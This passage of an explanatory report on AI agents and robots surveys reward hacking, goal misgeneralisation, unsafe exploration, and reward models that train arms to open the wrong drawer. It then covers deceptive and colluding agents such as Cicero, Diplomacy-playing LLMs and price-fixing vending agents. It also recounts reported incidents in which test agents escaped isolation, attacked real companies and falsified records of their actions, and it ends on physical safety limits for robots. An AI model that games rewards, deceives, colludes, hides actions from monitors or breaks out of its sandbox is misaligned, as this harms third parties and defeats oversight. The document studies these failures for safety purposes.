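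Comparison with the baseline shows that the new recipe was cheaper, but not how much GPT-5's choices contributed to the saving. With an average of 6,000 mixtures a round, a conventional statistical optimiser might also have beaten the old record. A fair test would give GPT-5 and the optimiser the same laboratory, starting information and number of experiments. Either way, GPT-5 didn't need to learn how to pipette, because the laboratory could already do it.

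### What existing tools add

Giving the same model different tools is the clearest way to measure what each tool contributes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that language models directing a simulated arm one movement at a time completed at most 5.5% of household tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA). But the combination usually did worse than the VLA alone, because the language models sometimes overruled the VLA when it was right. The VLA supplied most of the skill, and the best language models helped only on tasks it couldn't do by itself.

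GPT-6 Astra and other models released since then are much better at moving an arm themselves. Leet and colleagues tested nine models on six tasks with real arms. The models specified where each gripper should go and how far it should open, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. With at most 40 actions per attempt, the best models averaged 45–48% on a scale that gives credit for partly completed tasks, and full completion was relatively rare.

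The trend in the best scores between July and October 2026 corresponds to a doubling every 54 days. It can't continue for long at that rate, because a score of 48% can double only once more before it reaches the maximum. (These guards and limits concern motion, not purpose. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports a separate test in which Astra rarely refused a dangerous instruction.)

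These models often recover from mistakes, which policies trained only by imitation do poorly. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's actions in 12 sets of manipulation tasks and found that half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. Astra almost never went for the wrong object and had trouble mostly with grasping and alignment. Astra itself judged which of its actions had failed, but its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400.

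Ready-made tools still help such models. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one coding agent write tools for complete motions, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Other models then used the tools on five simulated tasks. Average success across four models rose from 18% with direct control to 53% with the tools. A good deal of this gain came from one task, because its tool contained much of the solution. Excluding that task, average success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

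Two models succeeded 56% of the time when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one, but only 24% when they wrote the whole program in advance. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached 60%, close to the 58% of the best robot-trained policy on the public leaderboard, although the two were tested under different rules. A person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so better tools alone wouldn't close the gap between the models and a person.

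General models can therefore do useful physical work without robot training when the tools already contain the necessary skill and mistakes are easy to correct. This is consistent with the skill claim, because engineers or earlier training put most of the physical skill into the controller. Astra's control of real arms is harder to reconcile with that claim, because Astra placed the grippers itself and had no practice on those tasks. However, it relied on software to work out the joint angles, and OpenAI may have included robot data in its training.

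## When agents exploit the reward or explore dangerously

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a number to maximise, but its designers usually want a result, such as a boat winning a race or a hand picking up a ball. They therefore reward something measurable that usually accompanies that result, such as points or a good rating. Training then favours whatever raises the number, even if the intended result doesn't follow.

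*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over instead of stacking it. This is specification gaming, like the box-riding in hide-and-seek. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found the trick, so a flaw in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve.

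### The boat and the hand

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

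A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, a boat that hits them all and finishes earns 400 points, and its game ends. A boat that circles and hits three targets every 5 seconds earns 6 points a second, so it passes 400 points after 67 seconds. In a three-minute game it earns 1,080 points, so finishing would score higher only if it earned a bonus of more than 680 points.

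Developers can ask people to judge an agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula to score it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watches two video clips and picks the better one. The algorithm uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and the agent trains on those predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

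The method failed on a grasping task. The simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Reward models of this kind typically assume that

probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If people can't tell a real grasp from hovering that looks like one, they choose each about half the time, and both get the same reward. Hovering is easier, and the agent gets no extra reward for learning to grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

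### Wrong rewards, faulty simulators and wrong goals

The rewards for the boat and the hand didn't match what their designers wanted. An agent can also exploit an error in the simulator, or learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. These three failures look alike during training, when the reward is high, but differ afterwards.

| Failure | Example | Reward in the new setting | What needs fixing |
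|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Boat circles for points | Still high | The reward |
| Exploited simulator error | Simulated walker hooks its legs together and slides along the ground | Low on a real robot | The simulated physics |
| Wrong goal from a correct reward | Game character runs past the coin it should collect | Low | The variety of training situations |

Krakovna and colleagues count simulator errors as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the task's specification. These errors widen the reality gap, but a test on hardware will usually expose them. The same kind of mistake can matter outside simulators. For example, the designers of a traffic-control system may assume that the routing software has no bugs, and the system may then find one.

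### CoinRun

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, any collision with an obstacle kills it, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

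Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the agents couldn't learn the difference from the reward.

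An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A second network, which predicted future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on those values. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

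Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before agents stopped heading for the corner. Adding variety to the training levels is an easy remedy, but someone must first notice that the reward is always in the same place.

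### Why exploration endangers a body

The boat, the hand and the coin were all simulated, so these mistakes hurt nobody. On a physical robot, a single exploratory action can do permanent damage. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and explores by choosing 5% of them at random makes a random move every two seconds on average.

Rare accidents are especially hard to learn about from experience. To be 95% confident that an action injures someone less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without an injury. At one minute per attempt, that would take about three weeks of nonstop testing.

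*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for each collision. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost at each step, and *d* is the limit on expected cost. A common method trains the agent on reward − λ × cost. It raises the penalty λ when the measured average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

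The limit applies to an average, which can hide severe accidents. Suppose two delivery robots have the following records, ignoring discounting:

| | Robot that often bumps into things | Robot that rarely crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Cost 1, in one trial in 10 | Cost 100, in one trial in 1,000 |
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trials | 1 | 10 |

Both robots satisfy a limit of 0.1, but at 200 deliveries a day, the second has a severe crash every five days on average. Training may not reveal the danger, because a batch of 500 trials has a 61% chance of containing no crash. In that case, the algorithm would measure a cost of zero and lower the penalty.

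A limit on the average cost of the worst trials, a measure known as *conditional value at risk*, does distinguish the robots. It still requires enough data to include crashes, and someone has to decide how much worse a crash is than a bump, such as 100 times as bad.

### What safe-learning methods assume

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, and requires

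h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

Let *h* be the robot's distance from a person minus half a metre, and let α be 0.1. At a distance of 1.5 metres, *h* is 1, so the robot may approach by at most 10 centimetres in the next step, and by less as it gets closer. If the policy outputs a larger move, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. The guarantee depends on the robot locating the person correctly, having an accurate model of its own motion, and always having a permitted action available. Someone who steps forward quickly can violate these assumptions unless the designers allowed for that speed.

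Another method, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and tries new ones only when a statistical model predicts with high confidence that they are safe too. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used it in 2016 to tune a real quadrotor's controller. SafeOpt assumes performance changes smoothly with the settings, and it suits a handful of settings rather than a network with billions of parameters. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to large robot models in simulated homes and reported far fewer safety violations. It limits expected cost, so it has the averaging problem, and its costs are measured in a simulator.

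Developers can also restrict what the robot tries. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm with a method that leaves a policy learned by imitation unchanged and adjusts only the random noise fed into it. In the earlier example of a cup in the robot's path, the noise determined whether the robot passed on the left or the right, so reinforcement learning could compare the two sides without trying to go straight through the cup. This makes exploration much less erratic, but it assumes that everything the imitating policy might do is acceptable, which is doubtful in unfamiliar situations.

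### Reward models on real robots

Even a robot that explores safely needs some measure of whether it has succeeded, and physical environments don't usually provide one. Developers increasingly use vision-language models to assign rewards from video of the robot. Lee and colleagues tested 22 such models on 2,831 robot recordings with human-checked scores from 1 to 5. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

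The researchers then used some of these rewards to train the real arm. When the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, the arm's success rate rose from 5% to 10% with Gemini's rewards, 50% with RoboReward's and 75% with a person's. When the task was to open a drawer, it rose from 10% to 45%, 80% and 90%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is unlikely to be luck, but the person's lead over RoboReward could be.

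A reward model's score can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each recording without changing what it meant. One model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

The largest changes in wording turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. With these changes, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated 61% of recordings a success under one wording and a failure under another, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for RoboReward 8B. The comparison may favour the last two, because Claude helped filter the rewordings and RoboReward was trained on related data.

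### Opening the wrong drawer

Errors do the most damage when training pushes a policy toward them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using several rewards.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer, a published reward model | 27.4% | 25.0% |
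| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| The simulator's own record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would think both reward models had worked. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was an opened upper drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

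Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that also penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong drawers. All other failures, 69% of attempts, averaged about 0.18. Using these averages, if β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong drawers rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall to 47%. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score slightly worse than successes, because most of the attempts they replace score much worse.

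The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record.

### When one model sets the tasks and another scores them

In SIMA 2's practice loop, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another, the reward model, scored the attempts. The SIMA Team note that the task setter can also receive test results and steer practice toward the agent's weak skills. If the reward model also produces those results, its mistakes can affect both which tasks the agent practises and what it learns from them.

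Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds at a new task in 10 of 100 attempts, the reward model accepts 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the attempts that training reinforces are failures. An impossible task would appear to have a 10% success rate, which makes it look hard but worth practising, even though practice could only make the agent better at fooling the reward model.

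### How far better rewards and human checks go

These problems are arguably manageable. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports that guidance from its reward model corrected several kinds of failure on real robots. Some of the failures above had simple remedies, such as adding white lines to the scene or moving a few coins.

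Luo and colleagues offer a check that developers can run before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, have a person or a simulator label the outcomes, and score every attempt with the reward model. Training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one stacking task, it correctly identified which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. After training, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

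They fixed this by putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place after each simulated attempt, then rendering the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing extra. Success in simulation rose to 31.3% and the wrong-drawer rate was 16.0%, almost the same results as training on the simulator's own record. Training more gently only slowed the growth of the error.

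These results support human checks more than reliance on a reward model's accuracy. RoboReward 8B had the best average accuracy in Lee and colleagues' test, and its training data deliberately paired videos with the wrong instructions, yet it still rewarded opening the wrong drawer. The repair requires a simulator that can put objects back, although policies trained that way kept their advantage on the real arm. For the human check, someone must decide in advance which outcomes to label. If the arm opens the right drawer but breaks a glass on the way, the attempt counts as a success unless broken glasses are one of those outcomes.

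## Deception and coordination among agents, in games and on real networks

Other agents have their own goals and can respond, whereas the reward model that a robot arm exploits by opening the wrong drawer stays the same throughout training. These agents may keep or break promises, carry out threats or form alliances against others, and an agent that learns by trial and error will pick up any of these behaviors if it earns more reward.

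### When a lie or a promise pays

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) begins with three classic two-player games. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs for one player, and the other player's follow the same pattern.

| Game | Both cooperate | I cooperate, you defect | I defect, you cooperate | Both defect |
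|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. If the players can talk first, a defector who persuades the other to cooperate gets 4 points instead of 1, so learning to make false promises is useful. In Chicken, threats are useful because a player who is sure the other will defect does best to give way and get 1 point rather than 0, which leaves 4 for the player who made the threat. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too, so an honest promise can earn both players 4 points.

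Repetition makes cooperation more attractive. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma continues after each round with probability γ, and the other player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − γ) on average, while defecting from the start earns 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more. At γ = 0.9, cooperating earns an average of 30 points, compared with 13 for defecting.

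Cooperation becomes *collusion* when it harms people outside the group. If two shops cooperate to keep prices high, for example, their customers lose. Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market without exchanging messages. When one program cut its price, the other responded with a price war, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

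Bluffing depends on hidden information. A poker player with a worthless hand who bets 10 to win a pot of 10 profits on average if the opponent folds more than half the time. An agent can learn to make such bets through self-play, without being taught what a bluff is.

### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues studied agents that have to learn *how* to cooperate or defect, instead of simply choosing one. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired.

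After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the opponent for longer. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn more if they are close together when the prey is caught. Larger rewards for joint captures produced more joint hunting. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

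Leibo and colleagues also measured the average payoffs when aggressive and peaceful policies played each other. Both games often produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone would lead one to expect similar behaviour in both. But giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability can therefore make agents either more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour takes more skill. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the agents had no language for making promises or threats.

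### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. An agent trained only by self-play could develop habits that work with its own copies but that people don't understand, which is a serious problem in a game where players need allies.

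Meta announced Cicero in November 2022. It chose moves and wrote messages as follows:

1. A model trained on human games predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning program looked for moves that did well against those predictions. It favoured moves with a high expected value but penalised departures from human play, using the same kind of formula as Luo and colleagues' explanation of the wrong-drawer result.
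3. Cicero's planned move, along with a move it expected or wanted from the other player, went to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote a message to fit them.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to damage Cicero's position.

As new messages arrived, Cicero repeated the process, so its plan could change before the moves were due.

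Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. The claim had a basis in the design, because the language model received the move Cicero actually planned at that moment. If Cicero promised support and later found a better move, its designers could say it had changed its plan rather than lied.

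Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled. A change of plan doesn't explain this well, since Cicero made the agreement with Germany first. In response to press questions, Meta said that Cicero was a research project trained only to play Diplomacy.

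Critics who say Cicero sometimes deceived other players have the better case, but a few examples from more than 5,000 messages don't show how often it did so or whether deception won it many games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero in about two dozen games with people and found that it outplayed them strategically but was poor at deceiving and persuading them. Its success seems to have come mostly from planning.

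### Language models at the table

General language models can now negotiate in Diplomacy without the separate planner and years of human games that Cicero needed. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 models play the game against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful and the most prone to betraying its allies. In one game it drew Claude Opus 4 away from an alliance by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then eliminated Opus.

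Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in the party game Among Us, where a hidden impostor kills other players and must persuade the survivors not to vote it off the ship. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length were much better at deceiving than at spotting deception. The researchers also trained simple detectors on the internal activations of models told to be dishonest. Given one deceptive and one honest statement from Among Us, the detectors scored the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time.

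Agents have also colluded on prices. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulated market in which Claude Opus 4.6 and other models ran competing vending machines. Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors proposing common prices, and counted it as a success when they raised theirs. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

A lie in Among Us shows that a model can deceive, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside games, because the rules require the impostor to lie. The best evidence on whether bad habits learned in one setting spread to others comes from coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model in environments where it learned to cheat on programming tests. It then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant to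 detect cheating. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

So a habit seems less likely to spread when training presents it as permitted, which is mildly reassuring about social games. But that reassurance depends heavily on the agent correctly recognising whether it is in a game.

### The attack on Hugging Face

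In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task without internet access. Some of them reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

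Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers had not intended this, and estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

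The agents soon worked out the answers to their tasks but didn't submit them. They had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had found each answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Hundreds of them instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and METR thinks most of them wanted information about the scorer more than answers to copy.

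The agents quickly organised themselves and developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed some of the work on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. METR looked for free-riding and didn't notice any.

From the Prisoner's Dilemma, we would expect agents that cared only about their own scores to free-ride often. But these agents were mostly copies of one model, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They may have also collaborated where nobody wanted them to because of that training. Collusion between copies of a model could therefore need much less bargaining than collusion between rival shops.

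METR read the agents' reasoning and found that many recognised the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This contradicts an earlier report in July by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents hadn't known they were hacking and may not even have thought of it as cheating. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, although it was probably involved in the attack. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

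The agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the cases METR examined. They said they were trying to fool the imagined scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding from people.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand very long records. That model had taken part in the attack and, according to METR, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. The counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable, but the figures on motives are less certain. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except what it notes.

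### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of these runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment.

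In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of company data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

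The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Agent | What it concluded about its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the OpenAI agents that METR studied | Real, and outside the task | Continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, though in two of four runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
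| Anthropic's research model | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Anthropic's newest model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic notes that this model behaved best but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

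In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it also blamed its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The revised diagnosis fits the evidence better, especially for Opus 4.7. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company for taking about three months to notice the earliest of these incidents.

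### Four explanations

Faulty isolation explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a further case in which the isolation was not at fault, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

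Mistaking a real system for a simulated one explains much of what happened at Anthropic, because the instructions were false and realistic details are normal in such tests. It explains very little of what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents often acknowledged that they were outside their task. It also doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5, which reached its conclusion on poor evidence and never reconsidered it, even when strangers' systems began to install the software.

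*Task pressure* was present in nearly all these runs. OpenAI's agents often had impossible tasks, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents the model turned to the internet after failing to reach its fictional target. Pressure explains why the agents looked for another way. It doesn't explain why so few gave up when the only way left was to attack someone else, since an agent can report that its task is impossible.

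A *learned strategy* seems most plausible in that gap. If training has often rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, they may keep doing it when the obstacle is a rule or another company's security. OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack (CyberScoop, 2026). According to METR, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The habit was therefore older than the July tests, but these reports don't establish which rewards produced it. METR's investigation didn't cover the training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

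Developers could test whether task pressure or habits learned in training caused the attacks. They could give the same model possible and impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, with and without an approved way to report that a task can't be done. If the attacks stopped when agents could make that report, task pressure would be the main cause. If they continued, or also occurred on possible tasks, training would be a more likely cause. For now, the most likely explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents had learned to work around obstacles, were given impossible tasks, and could reach real targets because they were poorly isolated. False beliefs played a larger part at Anthropic.

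### What the companies changed

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents earlier. The agents had gained administrator access to the shared service by 26 June and caused an outage there on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, wiped the service and restarted on 7 July, but the agents were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

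OpenAI has since shut down the research model. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises tighter network protections, stricter confinement of agents, changes to training and a central incident response team. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. That is a good reason to run some of them during tests, although developers turn them off to measure what a model can do without them.

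Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the start of September. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to security work and planned new rules for outside testers. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it was fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, but that this gets harder as models advance.

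OpenAI also plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning. In July, a monitor would have found plenty of evidence there, because the agents discussed their plans openly even while falsifying records of their actions. METR suspects they were open partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If training began to penalise incriminating reasoning, agents might learn to omit it while still carrying out their plans.

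## Preventing physical harm from robots

A kitchen robot can injure someone while carrying out an ordinary request, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get past several barriers before they could do any damage. Updating the robot's software afterwards won't undo the injury. Such injuries can happen in at least five ways.

| Route to injury | Example | Protection that can still work if the AI model is wrong |
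|---|---|---|
| Excess force or speed | An arm swings into someone's shoulder | Weaker motors, padding, a speed limit in the controller |
| Perception error | A robot takes a crouching person for a box | A separate sensor that stops the robot |
| Failure to see the danger | A robot hands a toddler hot coffee | A person who has to approve the action |
| Harmful instruction | Someone tells a robot to take a patient's crutches | Approval, and limits on who may give orders |
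| Intrusion | An attacker sends motor commands over a network | Access controls, and limits that no network command can change |

A robot can pass a toddler a cup of coffee slowly and without touching anyone, so sensors that measure only force and distance would detect nothing wrong. Recognising the danger requires *semantic safety*, which means judging whether an action is dangerous from what the objects and situation mean, as well as from force and distance.

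### Why a text refusal does not make a motion safe

Much of the work on making language models safe concerns what they write. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 complies with the company's content policies about as well as the general Gemini model it came from. But many injuries would result from requests that a model should accept, such as "bring me the kettle", where safety depends on the path the robot takes as it carries the kettle through the room.

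Some robot models, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, output only robot actions, so they can't refuse a request in words. Google DeepMind counts the action-only output as an advantage because the model can't produce harmful text.

A planner can refuse a harmful job, but it usually sends the vision-language-action model (VLA) one step at a time. "Pour the bottle into the glass" is harmless if the bottle contains water, but a VLA that receives only this step may have no way to detect that the bottle contains bleach.

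A refusal also doesn't stop the robot by itself. Other software has to turn it into a command to the motors, and until then the robot may keep following its last action chunk. Even stopping isn't always safe. For example, stopping while carrying a pan of boiling water leaves the robot holding the pan.

### Limits on force

The most dependable protections are independent of the AI model. For example, a designer can fit motors too weak to crush a hand, round off the robot's edges and pad its arm.

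A simple model shows how speed affects a collision. Suppose an arm with an effective mass *m* hits part of a person's body at speed *v*, and that part of the body behaves like a spring with stiffness *k*. If all the arm's energy goes into compressing the spring, the peak force *F* is

F = v × √(m × k)

With *m* = 4 kilograms and *k* = 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 1 metre per second produces a peak force of 316 newtons. To keep the force below 140 newtons, the arm must move at no more than 0.44 metres per second. Halving the speed halves the force, whereas halving the mass reduces it by only 29%.

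The formula doesn't apply to a hand trapped against a table, because the motors keep pushing. It also doesn't account for sharpness, and a knife can cut at forces far below 140 newtons. Designers can't always choose weak motors, either. Lifting a 20-kilogram box takes about 200 newtons, so a robot that can do this could also push a person that hard.

Collision avoidance is meant to prevent contact. A motion planner searches for a path that keeps every part of the robot away from obstacles, and a filter such as a control barrier function can correct individual movements. Both depend on accurate data about the positions of the robot and everything around it. They also need exceptions for useful contact, such as helping a person put on a coat.

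### How much distance a stop needs

Strong or fast robots usually have to stop before a person reaches them. In *separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance gets too small. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people, gives the minimum as a sum:

protective separation distance = human travel + robot travel before braking + braking distance + margins

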